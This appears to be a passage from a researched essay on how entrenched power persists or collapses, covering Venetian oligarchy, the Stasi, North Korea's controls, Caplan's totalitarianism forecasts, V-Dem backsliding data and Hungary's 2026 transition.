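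In Puga and Trefler's model, the nobles had to share their privileges so widely because they needed enough Council members to hold off a revolt. Each member is worth *β* outsiders in a fight, because members control the state's forces, and a revolt succeeds only if its supporters are stronger than the members. For example, a city of 100 people might have 10 rich members, 30 people of middling wealth and 60 poor people, with *β* equal to 3. Closing the Council harms the middling group, who had hoped to join it. The members' strength is 3 × 10 = 30, just enough to hold off those 30 people. Closing trade harms all 90 outsiders, so the members first have to admit another 15 people, which gives them a strength of 3 × 25 = 75 against the 75 who remain outside.

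The nobles can shut everyone else out of trade only if they make up at least 1/(1 + *β*) of the population, which is 25% when *β* is 3 and 1% when *β* is 99. Better weapons, police or anything else that makes each insider stronger reduces the number of people who need a share of the gains. The model was designed to explain Venetian history, so its fit with that history is weak evidence for it, but the arithmetic applies wherever a minority holds power by force.

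No single Venetian held this power. When Doge Falier tried to overthrow the Great Council in 1355, the Council of Ten quickly defeated him. The nobles continued to limit the doge's power, but most Venetians had no way to check the nobles.

### Entrenchment without violence, and fragility

Centralisation can also become hard to reverse where nobody uses force. The political scientist Kollman studied the United States government, the Catholic Church, General Motors and the European Union in *Perils of Centralization*. In Kollman's account, local units first agree to pool some decisions in a central body where they have a voice. People then compete over policy at the centre. When a crisis comes, the units grant the executive extra powers, which outlast the crisis. Finally, local leaders' careers come to depend on the executive's success, so few still want to take power back.

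Kollman concludes that all of these except the European Union are locked into centralisation. He doesn't conclude that executives always become all-powerful, and an American president still needs others' cooperation to govern. He also doesn't claim to have shown that the pattern holds generally, and notes that Canada and India have returned real authority to their provinces and states. This may be because their executives answer to parliaments whose members represent local areas.

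By contrast, Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that concentrated wealth and power made past states fragile, because elites extracted too much and fought one another, leaving societies less able to withstand shocks. China's short dynasties and shrinking tax revenues fit this view. Venice fits it less well, since its closed nobility lasted for more than 470 years after 1323. Fragility also doesn't guarantee that a society will recover from centralised rule. The Chinese state collapsed many times, but for two thousand years another emperor eventually took power.

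Foreign pressure did more to open or end these systems than the few foreign conquests in Wang's table suggest. Wang argues that imperial China fell because emperors had left the state too weak to respond to foreign powers and internal revolts. In Venice, the Great Council admitted new families in 1381 after they had contributed heavily to a war against Genoa, but it never opened membership to the majority. In May 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the council voted to dissolve itself, an ending that would have been impossible in a world with no outside competitor.

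## Two police states: East Germany fell and North Korea did not

East Germany's communist rulers lost power in 1989 partly because the Soviet army stayed in its barracks, whereas Venice's nobles had given up when a foreign army arrived. North Korea's rulers are still in power, and their main foreign patron has never abandoned them.

East Germany and North Korea both grew out of zones that Soviet troops occupied in 1945. In each, a ruling party took over the economy, suppressed independent politics and built a dense surveillance system. Each also faced a richer rival state that shared its language and offered citizenship to people who escaped. East Germany held free elections in March 1990 and joined West Germany that October, while the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

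### How the Stasi watched East Germany

In June 1953, building workers in East Berlin went on strike against an order to do 10% more work for the same pay. Within two days there were strikes and protests across the country, and the government needed Soviet tanks and summary courts to survive. The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had given the party leadership no warning, and it spent the next 36 years trying to avoid being surprised again.

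The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff by 31 October 1989, up from 16,000 in 1956, according to *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015). That probably made it the largest secret police force relative to population. The Soviet KGB had one employee for almost 600 inhabitants. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs put the number of Stasi informers in 1989 at 189,000, compared with an earlier estimate of 174,000 (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008). The ratios below assume a population of 16.4 million.

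| Group | Number in 1989 | Inhabitants per member |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 180 |
| Informers | 189,000 | 87 |
| Both together | 280,015 | 59 |

Many of the informers did little spying. In some 30,000 cases, according to the essays in Münkel's collection, people only lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a letterbox. Another 33,000 informers supported the state so openly that few people confided in them. Fewer than 4,000, about 2% of the total, had to infiltrate groups that the Stasi considered hostile. Few of the full-time staff dealt with dissidents either. Main Department XX, which was responsible for the churches, culture and political opposition, had nearly 1,500 officers nationwide in autumn 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. The Stasi also employed passport inspectors at the border and the shop assistants on the estate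 where the party leaders lived.

Stasi officers chose their informers themselves and generally turned volunteers away because they distrusted their motives. They rarely used blackmail, since coerced informers were unreliable. Most recruits kept their normal jobs and met an officer in secret from time to time. People hid their opinions from the state because they could go to prison for disagreeing with it, so the Stasi needed informers in places like pubs and family parties to learn what they thought.

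It also opened letters and tapped telephones, but it had too few staff to read and listen to everything it could intercept. Machines in the Leipzig district could steam open and reseal up to 1,000 letters per shift. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one employee could read about 800 letters a day, or one every 36 seconds over an eight-hour shift. The historian Arno Polzin, writing in Münkel's collection, doubts that anyone could keep this up. By the late 1980s the Stasi had the equipment to tap 4,000 domestic calls at once. Monitoring that many lines around the clock would take at least 12,000 people in three shifts, and the department responsible had just over 1,000. A language model can now do much of the reading, but the Stasi could expand only by hiring, and after 1983 the state's financial crisis kept it from hiring many more people.

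The Stasi's staff recorded what they learned on paper. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives* lists 111 kilometres of surviving records and about 41 million index cards from some 5,700 card indexes. To look somebody up, an officer began with an index of real names, called F 16. The card gave a registration number, which the officer used to find the type of case and the unit in charge of it in a second index, F 22. Keeping the two indexes apart protected informers, because neither card alone revealed that a named person was working for the Stasi, but it also made every search slow.

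The Stasi's county offices sent reports to its district offices, which selected material for Berlin. There, a central group wrote summaries for a short list of named leaders. Those leaders did not always want the information, and a ruler who punishes bad news can be badly informed even with many informers. In 1957 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, complained that reports on the public mood damaged the party and spread the enemy's propaganda legally. The Stasi discontinued its regular bulletin that year, though it later resumed reporting on the public mood.

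In its early years the Stasi often used its information to arrest people. In the 1970s East Germany wanted international recognition and open repression became embarrassing, so the Stasi turned to *Zersetzung* (decomposition), its term for finding an opposition group's weak points and using them to split or paralyse it. An informer might spread a false story about a member with just enough truth to be believable. The authorities also kept suspects out of university or blocked their promotion, and often made trouble for their relatives.

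### Autumn 1989

In January 1989 Ulbricht's successor, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall would still stand in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. On 31 August the Stasi minister, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. One colonel told him that it would not happen, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

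By then East Germans were already escaping across a border that their government did not control. Hungary had begun to dismantle its fence with Austria in May, and on 11 September it let East Germans leave for the West. Tens of thousands left within weeks. Others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. On 3 October East Germany stopped its citizens from travelling freely to Czechoslovakia, trapping many people who had been planning to leave.

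The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) that emigration had weakened protest for most of East Germany's history because the most discontented people left. In 1989 emigration and protest began to reinforce each other. Mass departures showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy, and some demonstrators chanted that they were staying.

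In Leipzig, marches had begun to follow the Monday evening prayers for peace at St Nicholas's Church. About a thousand people took part in early September, and well over 10,000 on 2 October. Before the march on 9 October, a local newspaper printed a militia commander's threat to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. People took the threat seriously because the East German parliament had endorsed the massacre in Beijing in June. Hospitals prepared for casualties, and several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen took up positions around the city centre.

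About 70,000 people came. Six prominent citizens, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries, had written an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. The acting head of the local party, Helmut Hackenberg, phoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the leadership, promised to call back. While Hackenberg waited, the crowd set off around the ring road, and he and the police commanders decided to pull their men back. Krenz called to approve the decision after the march had passed.

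Historians still argue over how much credit each of these people deserves. Nobody in Berlin gave a clear order to shoot or to hold fire that evening, so local officials had to decide whether to start a massacre, and they didn't know whether their superiors would defend them afterwards. Four days later Honecker signed an order banning the use of firearms against demonstrators.

More than 300,000 Soviet troops were stationed in East Germany. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that they would not rescue allied governments from their own people. The Soviet ambassador, Vyacheslav Kochemasov, later said he had told their commander to keep them in barracks.

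After the march of 9 October ended peacefully, joining the next one looked much safer, and turnout in Leipzig rose to more than 100,000 a week later. This was the kind of cascade that Kuran's model describes. Honecker's colleagues replaced him with Krenz on 17 October, but this did not save the regime. On 9 November a party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied immediately. Crowds gathered at the Berlin crossings, and late that evening the Stasi officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse opened the gate without orders.

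The ministry outlasted the Wall by only a few months. Parliament renamed it on 17 November, and citizens occupied its Erfurt office on 4 December, as the Stasi Records Archive recounts. Crowds stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January. Stasi employees were heavily armed, but according to the essays in Münkel's collection, they did not resist the opening of the Wall, the occupation of their offices or the dissolution of their ministry. Gorbachev's reforms had unsettled many of them for years. They had also watched West Germany buy the freedom of dissidents they had helped to imprison. Nearly all were party members trained to carry out the party's line, but by autumn 1989 the party no longer had a line for them to carry out.

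The Stasi knew about the Monday marches, so better surveillance would not obviously have saved the regime. It lacked people willing to shoot and a leadership willing to order them to. In 1953 the secret police were a fraction of their later size and failed completely, yet the government survived. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), a study of the 1953 protests, notes that the uprising would arguably have ended the dictatorship if the Soviet military had not intervened. By 1989 the Stasi was far larger, but it could not make up for the loss of Soviet tanks. The economy and the opposition had changed too, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it suggests that East Germany's rulers depended more on foreign soldiers than on their own informers.

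### The damage that outlasted the Stasi

The informers had a lasting effect on the people they watched. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) compared East Germans who had lived in more and less heavily watched places. Because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual, the economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory, while almost all other policy came from Berlin. They then used informer density in the rest of each district to predict the density in each county, which removed differences caused by conditions in the county itself.

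The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 inhabitants. The table shows the estimated effect of adding 14 more per 10,000, which is one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties differed.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | Down 4.5 percentage points |
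| Monthly income of those in work | Down €84, or about 5.5% |
| Share of time spent unemployed | Up 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Down 1.6 percentage points |

The effect of surveillance on any one person's trust is small. The effect on income is larger, about what people lose from 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and lower educational attainment seems to explain much of that loss. Political interest was already lower in heavily watched counties just after reunification, while the gaps in income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. Turnout in those counties was also lower in the 1990 elections, before most people could read their files, so later revelations about who had informed on whom did not cause the damage.

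These results depend heavily on the research design. Across all counties, people in places with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, and the relationship became clearly negative only in the comparison of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi may have concentrated on places with more trust and more economic potential. If those neighbouring counties differed in some other way, the estimates would be wrong. The estimates also leave out any harm the Stasi did equally everywhere, so the total damage could be larger.

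The effects were weaker among the respondents' children, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime. A society can therefore regain elections and courts long before its people trust one another again. East Germany also had an easier path than most, because it took over West Germany's constitution, currency and courts. If North Korea's government fell, South Korea might offer something similar, but the gap between the two Koreas is much wider than the gap between the two Germanys was.

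### How North Korea survived famine and two successions

North Korea applies its controls to whole families. In the late 1950s and 1960s, officials investigated what each person's ancestors had done under Japanese rule and during the Korean War, and sorted the population into a loyal core, a wavering middle and a hostile class. This classification, called *songbun*, passes from parent to child. It affects who can live in Pyongyang, attend a good university or join the party, although money now makes up for some of its effects. The state may also punish a political offender's relatives, sometimes across three generations. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated that political prison camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people.

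Being the first to protest is riskier when the state also punishes the protester's family. An East German dissident in the 1980s risked prison or a ruined career, and might end up in West Germany. A North Korean who shouts a slogan in the street may be sending their parents and children to a prison camp. Few people would start a protest knowing that, and their relatives have a strong reason to stop them.

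Every North Korean household belongs to an *inminban*, a neighbourhood unit of some 20 to 40 families. Its leader, usually a middle-aged woman, keeps track of who lives there and what they can afford, and reports to the police. Residents have to register overnight guests, and officials inspect homes at night to check. The leader knows everyone on her staircase, so the system doesn't need a card index like the Stasi's, which had 41 million entries. Nobody outside the country knows how many other informers there are.

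The regime could plausibly have fallen during the famine of the mid-1990s. The Soviet Union had stopped supplying cheap fuel and fertiliser, floods ruined harvests, and the public rationing system broke down. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), estimate that between 600,000 and a million people died, or 3% to 5% of the population. The government gave priority to the army and the capital, where an uprising would have been most dangerous. The hardest-hit provinces were in the north-east, far from Pyongyang. Hungry people there spent their days looking for food, and many began to trade in illegal markets or crossed into China. Foreign food aid also helped the state survive.

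The markets that grew up during the famine gave ordinary people some independence from the state, so what has happened to them since helps show whether North Korea is recovering slowly or not at all. In November 2009 the government issued a new currency and limited how much old money each household could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. Prices soared, there were reports of scattered protests, and officials relaxed their restrictions on markets within months. Under Kim Jong Un the state at first tolerated more private trade, but since 2020 it has tightened control of trade and tried to take back the sale of grain. People have lost part of the room they won to earn a living, and they never gained any political rights.

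Kim Il Sung, the founder, died in July 1994, as the famine was approaching. His son Kim Jong Il had been preparing to succeed him for about 20 years and already commanded the army. The next succession was more hurried. Kim Jong Il had a stroke in 2008, introduced his son Kim Jong Un to the public in 2010 and died in December 2011. Kim Jong Un, still in his twenties when he took over, dismissed the chief of the general staff in the summer of 2012. In 2013 he ordered the execution of his uncle Jang Song Thaek, perhaps the second most powerful man in the country. In 2017 Kim Jong Un's half-brother Kim Jong Nam, a possible rival, was killed with nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport.

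*Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) describes how the Kims kept the elite loyal through the first of these successions. They gave senior people good flats, imported goods and jobs they could make money from, and set several security agencies to watch one another and the army. Senior officials also have a lot to fear from change. In East Germany, former officials mostly lost their jobs and status, and a few went to prison. North Korea's officials have been party to much worse crimes, and would have to compete with far richer and better-educated South Koreans if the two states united. They may therefore prefer even a bad ruler from the Kim family to the end of the family's rule.

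North Korea also avoided the kind of open border that brought down East Germany. Hungary let East Germans through, whereas China treats North Koreans who cross its border as illegal migrants and sends many of them back. After closing its borders during the pandemic, North Korea built hundreds of kilometres of new fencing along the frontier with China. The number of North Koreans reaching South Korea fell from 2,914 in 2009 to 1,047 in 2019 and 63 in 2021, then rose to 236 in 2024. China supplies North Korea with fuel and food and has accounted for more than 90% of its recorded trade in most recent years. China's leaders don't want a collapse that would send refugees into China or bring American troops to their border. North Korea has also tested nuclear weapons since 2006, and these weapons make it much less likely that a foreign army will remove the regime.

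### Phones that report on their owners

Digital technology has become part of these controls. Several million North Koreans have mobile phones, which connect to a domestic network but not to the internet. The phones open only media files that the government has signed or that the same device created, so a South Korean film copied from a friend will not play. In 2015 the German researchers Florian Grunow and Niklas Schiess analysed Red Star, the country's computer operating system, and found that it secretly adds a mark to documents, pictures and videos. The marks accumulate as a file passes between computers, so investigators can trace who shared it.

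In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of North Korea the year before. The phone took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder the owner could not open. When the user typed the Korean name for South Korea, the phone replaced it with "puppet state". A law from December 2020 allows long sentences for people who watch South Korean programmes and the death penalty for some who distribute them. In September 2025 the UN human rights office concluded, based on interviews with more than 300 people who had left the country, that surveillance had become more pervasive over the previous decade, partly because of new technology.

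None of this requires advanced AI. Screenshots, file signatures and hidden marks were all possible decades ago. They work because the state controls every device on sale and can keep out the rest, whereas East Germany couldn't stop Western television signals at the border. The system also still relies on inspectors to seize phones and look through the stored pictures, and escapees often say that a bribe can persuade them not to. Martyn Williams and Natalia Slavney, writing for the website 38 North in 2024, found that cameras were spreading through schools, workplaces and streets, but that unreliable electricity and limited networks held back automated monitoring of the whole country, so neighbourhood leaders probably matter more than cameras for now.

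### Caplan's thesis about succession and comparison

In a 2005 preview of his work on Econlib, an economics website, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a more general account of why such regimes end. He asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China changed course largely after a leader's death. Killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy after Mao died. On this view, a totalitarian state survives if it can reliably choose successors who believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them to keep up, and what they see may destroy their faith. Forethought also cites Caplan's explanation for the Soviet case, that party members could see that people in other societies were richer and happier.

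East Germany fits this only indirectly. Honecker fell after the protests had begun, and his successor lasted less than two months. The succession that mattered was in Moscow, where Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and began to change what the Soviet army would do for its allies.

The evidence is mixed on whether being able to compare their lives with those of people elsewhere turns people against a regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but reception around Dresden was poor. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference and found that people with access to Western television were more satisfied with the East German regime, apparently because it entertained them. Direct experience of another government may have had a different effect. In 1945 American and British troops briefly held part of what became East Germany before handing it to the Soviets.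 *A Glimpse of Freedom* finds that municipalities on the American and British side of the line were about 15 percentage points more likely to have protests in 1953. Roughly 22% of all municipalities in the study had them. Knowing that others live better seems to threaten a regime less than having some experience of a different government, or a way to reach one.

North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. It has passed power on twice without liberalising, and its present ruler went to school in Switzerland. He evidently saw a richer and freer country and still kept the system he inherited. Hereditary rule may explain this better than any lack of information. Khrushchev could denounce Stalin and remain a good communist, but Kim Jong Un's claim to rule rests on being the founder's grandson. Caplan could reply that isolation has left North Korea far behind, as he would expect, and that China and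 nuclear weapons have protected it from the consequences.

Caplan (2008) turned his argument into a forecast in *The totalitarian threat*. He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would lower the estimate to 3% if parents could use it freely, but raise it to 10% if governments regulated it heavily, since a regime might then breed for obedience.

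Most of Caplan's 5% must therefore come from the possibility of a world government. If the world had to either become a single country or keep at least as many countries as it has now, his figures would imply about a 20% chance of a single country, because 20% of 25% is 5%. That is a large assumption for a forecast, and intermediate outcomes would change the figure. Still, the two police states give some support to the direction of his argument. East Germans could escape to Hungary and West Germany, which would have been impossible under one world regime. But outside powers can also prop up a dictatorship, as the Soviet Union did in East Germany in 1953 and China does in North Korea now, so having more than one country does not guarantee recovery.

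According to Forethought, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Other people remove most dictators before age does. This seems to contradict Caplan's emphasis on succession, but a small average increase can include a few very long reigns.

Suppose 20 dictators each have a 2% chance per year of dying of old age. Nineteen also face a 12% yearly risk of removal, so they last about seven years on average. Without ageing they would last a little over eight. The twentieth has crushed all opposition and faces a yearly removal risk of only 1%. He can expect to rule for 33 years with ageing and 100 years without it. The average gain across all 20 is about four and a half years, close to Sandberg's figure, even though the twentieth can expect to rule his country for 67 more years.

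Caplan worries about the few dictators who are already secure. Kim Il Sung was one of them. 80,000 Hours recounts that he tried to live longer by spending public money on longevity research and receiving blood transfusions from young Koreans. He died at 82, after 46 years in power, and his son kept the system.

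## Democracies that broke down and came back, 1900 to 2026

Honecker and the Kims never faced an election they could lose, but most autocracies today hold multiparty elections, and the ruler sometimes loses. The fullest record of how often democracies turn into autocracies and come back is from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden.

### How V-Dem counts falls and recoveries

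V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who rate features of a country's politics such as censorship and the fairness of elections. It combines their ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, the right to vote, and the freedom to speak and organise. The Liberal Democracy Index adds limits on the government, such as independent courts and a parliament that can check the executive.

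An episode of autocratisation is a run of years in which the electoral index falls substantially. The standard thresholds are a drop of at least 0.01 in the first year and at least 0.1 in total. A coup can lower the index that much in a week, while an elected leader may take a decade. Democracy breaks down if the country also crosses V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists 21 countries so close to that line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side.

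A U-turn is an episode in which democratisation begins no more than five years after autocratisation ends and is partly a reaction to it. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Zambia, where the ruling party restricted free speech and assembly after 2011. The opposition mobilised in response and won the 2021 election. The paper contrasts Zambia with Ghana, which also recovered but which V-Dem does not count as a U-turn. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana in a coup on 31 December 1981 and ruled for over a decade, so the democratisation that began in 1992 had little to do with the regime he had overthrown.

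Nord and Lindberg (2025) report how often these things happened to countries that were democracies when the decline began.

| | 1900–2023 | 1994–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that began in democracies | 99 | 64 |
| Share in which democracy broke down | Roughly 80% | 82% (40 of the 49 with a known outcome) |
| Share with a breakdown and then a U-turn | 46% | 42% |

Countries that reversed a democratic decline usually did so quickly, on average within five years of its start. A breakdown therefore does not by itself rule out recovery.

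Fifteen of the 64 recent episodes were unfinished in 2023: democracy had weakened but not broken down. The breakdown rate since 1994 will be 63% if democracy survives in all fifteen countries and 86% if it survives in none. The data also leave out any later recoveries in another 13 countries, including Hungary, where democracy had already broken down and conditions were still getting worse, so no U-turn could have begun.

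Nord and Lindberg describe U-turns as increasingly common. There are certainly more of them, because more democracies have started to become less democratic, but the share of episodes that end in a U-turn has not clearly risen. That share is four percentage points lower since 1994 than over the whole period, but the gap means little because the percentages do not all use the same base.

Many of these recoveries came through elections. Where democratic decline stopped short of breakdown, voters had typically removed the leader responsible, as in Brazil and Poland. Legislatures could do very little once the decline had begun, and attempts to remove the leader by irregular means were the most likely to end in breakdown. After a breakdown, successful oppositions often coordinated around an election and combined mass protest, a united slate and pressure from abroad. Electoral defeat is a sixth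 way for concentrated rule to end, in addition to the five that ended older forms of it, but it is possible only where votes are counted honestly enough for the ruler to lose.

### Why recent recoveries seldom last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examined how long the improvements in V-Dem's U-turns lasted. Of 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022, 38 ended in autocracy, and 36 of those had also started there. They counted a return to democracy as enduring if the electoral index fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Of these recoveries, 81.8% of those before 1994 endured, but only 10.5% of those since then.

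The exact percentages are unreliable. Bianchi and colleagues give 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, but 81.8% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 19, and the two recent successes would be 9.5% of 21. Their data also stop in 2022, when five of the 21 U-turns ended. A country that completed its recovery after 2017 could not yet have passed the test, though it could already have failed it. Even if all five of the latest cases endured, the success rate since 1994 would be only a third.

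The test is also strict. A fall of 0.05 is half of what V-Dem requires for a new episode of autocratisation, so a country can fail the test and still be a democracy. V-Dem dates the end of a U-turn to the last year of improvement, so the five years start from a high point. But both features lower the success rate in every period, so they can't easily explain why the rate fell.

The fall may partly reflect a change in what countries were recovering from. The earlier cases include the Netherlands after the German occupation. An occupying army leaves when it loses the war, but an elected autocrat leaves behind judges, broadcasters and millions of supporters. These holdovers are the first of three causes that Bianchi and colleagues propose. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, but loyalists of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, still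 staffed many of the institutions he meant to reform. A new government can follow the rules and let the holdovers obstruct it, or it can break the rules, which weakens those rules further.

The second cause is that the winners often want power more than limits on it. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and tried to give the job to Rajapaksa. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema's predecessor had jailed him on trumped-up treason charges. As president, Hichilema first decriminalised criticism of the president, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organising and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law. By the end of 2025 V-Dem again classed Zambia as an autocracy, though close to the threshold for democracy.

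Third, conditions abroad and public attitudes have become less favourable. Western governments have cut funding for democracy abroad and criticise rigged elections less, partly because they fear driving countries towards China or Russia. Many voters also tolerate strongmen. Nayib Bukele of El Salvador has jailed about 2% of the population, many without due process, and his approval rating has exceeded 80%.

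Bianchi and colleagues support these causes with well-chosen cases, but only two recoveries since 1994 passed their test, so there are hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Holdovers and ambitious politicians also existed before 1994, so worse conditions abroad are the only clearly new cause. If they are the main cause, recovery could become easier again when those conditions improve.

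The two readings of the data are compatible because Nord and Lindberg measure whether a country returns to democracy, while Bianchi and colleagues measure whether it remains democratic. A country that recovers after five years and loses democracy again after another five is a success on the first measure and a failure on the second. If it keeps doing this, it will spend half its time under autocratic rule, as the earlier calculation of entry and exit rates implies. Mali and Malawi, the two recent recoveries that lasted five years, were both no longer democracies by the sixth.

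Frequent relapses are evidence against a general point of no return, because the new autocrats keep losing power too. A threshold might still exist if each bout of autocracy reduces a country's chance of regaining its earlier level of democracy, a possibility that Bianchi and colleagues suggest but do not test. The 2024 study by Nord and colleagues counts against it, since 93% of turnarounds restored or exceeded the country's earlier level, although many of those countries had not been democratic to begin with.

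### The world at the end of 2025

The latest V-Dem survey counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Autocracies have 74% of the world's people, up from about half in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, which combine fair elections with strong limits on the government. The average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995, but the level of democracy for the average person is back to where it was in 1978, because several of the most populous countries, including India, have become less free.

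Forty-four countries are autocratising and 18 are democratising. The number autocratising has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, but Nord and colleagues point out in the 2026 survey that some countries, such as Russia and Turkey, left the list because they had become stable autocracies. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have broken down. The United States joined the list and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Congress's power to check the president fell by a third on V-Dem's measure in 2025, while the quality of elections hardly changed.

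Ten of the 18 democratising countries, including Brazil, Poland, Botswana and Guatemala, are making U-turns, meaning that they are reversing an earlier decline in democracy. A country can be classed as a U-turn while still an autocracy, as Thailand is. Tunisia was classed as one until recently because President Saied held elections again after seizing power in 2021, although most parties boycotted them.

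### Hungary's change of government

Hungary had fallen further than any other country on the list. V-Dem rated it a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, took office in 2010, but has classed it as an autocracy since 2018. Orbán's government weakened the checks on its power, restricted the press and tilted elections in its favour.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party lost Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. Tisza, a centre-right party led by the former Fidesz supporter Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, according to *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (Report, 2026). Fidesz won 52 seats. It took ten of the 106 single-member constituencies, down from 87 in 2022. Turnout was a record 79%, and Orbán conceded quickly.

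*Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, credits Orbán's defeat to a campaign that visited more than 700 towns and villages and ran through some 2,500 semi-independent local groups. It also reports that AI-made propaganda for Orbán failed to persuade. As an advocacy network, D-Hub has reason to stress organisation, and voters may simply have tired of the government after 16 years.

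Under the electoral rules that had helped Orbán to entrench himself, Tisza won 71% of the seats with about 55% of the vote, much as Fidesz had won 68% of the seats with 54% in 2022. This gave Tisza enough seats to amend the constitution and the power to undo Orbán's work. In a proportional system it would have had about 110 seats, well short of the 133 needed for an amendment.

They used it quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, and as Bayer (2026), in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, reports, the limit also counts past terms. Orbán therefore cannot return to the job, and Magyar can serve at most two full terms. In July parliament passed a much broader amendment by 139 votes to six while Fidesz stayed away. Pro TV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* lists its main provisions:

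- The term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Magyar called Orbán's puppet, ended early.
- Constitutional judges must retire at 70.
- Nobody who has spent twelve years in parliament can stand for it again.
- The Constitutional Court may again review budget and tax matters.
- Fewer laws need a two-thirds majority, so a future government with an ordinary majority can change more of what it inherits.
- A new office will try to recover misused public assets.

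The retirement rule removed four of Hungary's 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president, Orbán ally Péter Polt, according to Bluewin's *The new prime minister is making sweeping changes*. The government had also suspended news broadcasts on public television and radio to make public media independent, according to Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president*.

Sulyok had refused to resign and argued that the amendment violated the separation of powers, but he signed it and left on 20 July. Human Rights Watch said that such constitutional manoeuvres recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International said that Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure. Sulyok's successor, András Baka, was himself removed as chief justice by Fidesz in 2011, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled the removal unlawful, according to Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament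 elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026). Before his election, Baka defended Magyar's approach, provided that it led to a new constitutional order. After taking his oath, he warned against building the new Hungary on revenge, according to The Standard's *Hungary parliament elects former supreme court head Andras Baka as president*.

Fidesz rejects Sulyok's dismissal and accuses the new government of tyranny. It re-elected Orbán as leader in June, although former loyalists had pressed him to leave politics (Jutarnji list, *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu*, 2026).

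Other parts of Orbán's system remain in force, including the constitution he introduced in 2011 and the electoral law. The government has begun to prepare replacements, and Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026) sets out the plan. Parliament is due to vote in February 2027 on rules for the drafting, which will take at least a year. The government will write the text, and a council of 40 people, ten of them appointed by Tisza, will advise it. Ministers intend to hold a referendum on the result but have not scheduled one.

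Hungarians have removed Orbán, who had concentrated a great deal of power, but Hungary has not yet fully recovered if recovery means effective limits on whoever governs. Magyar's party can still rewrite the constitution alone, as Orbán's could. Magyar says he wants to stop every new two-thirds majority from doing this, and the best evidence of recovery would be a rule that binds his own current majority.

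Poland's democracy declined less, but the damage has been harder to undo. The Law and Justice party (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023, took control of public broadcasting and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) places Poland among the countries that remained democracies throughout their decline. Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election, but it had neither the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution nor the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, resisted two bills to overhaul the tribunal. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also backed, won the election to succeed him.

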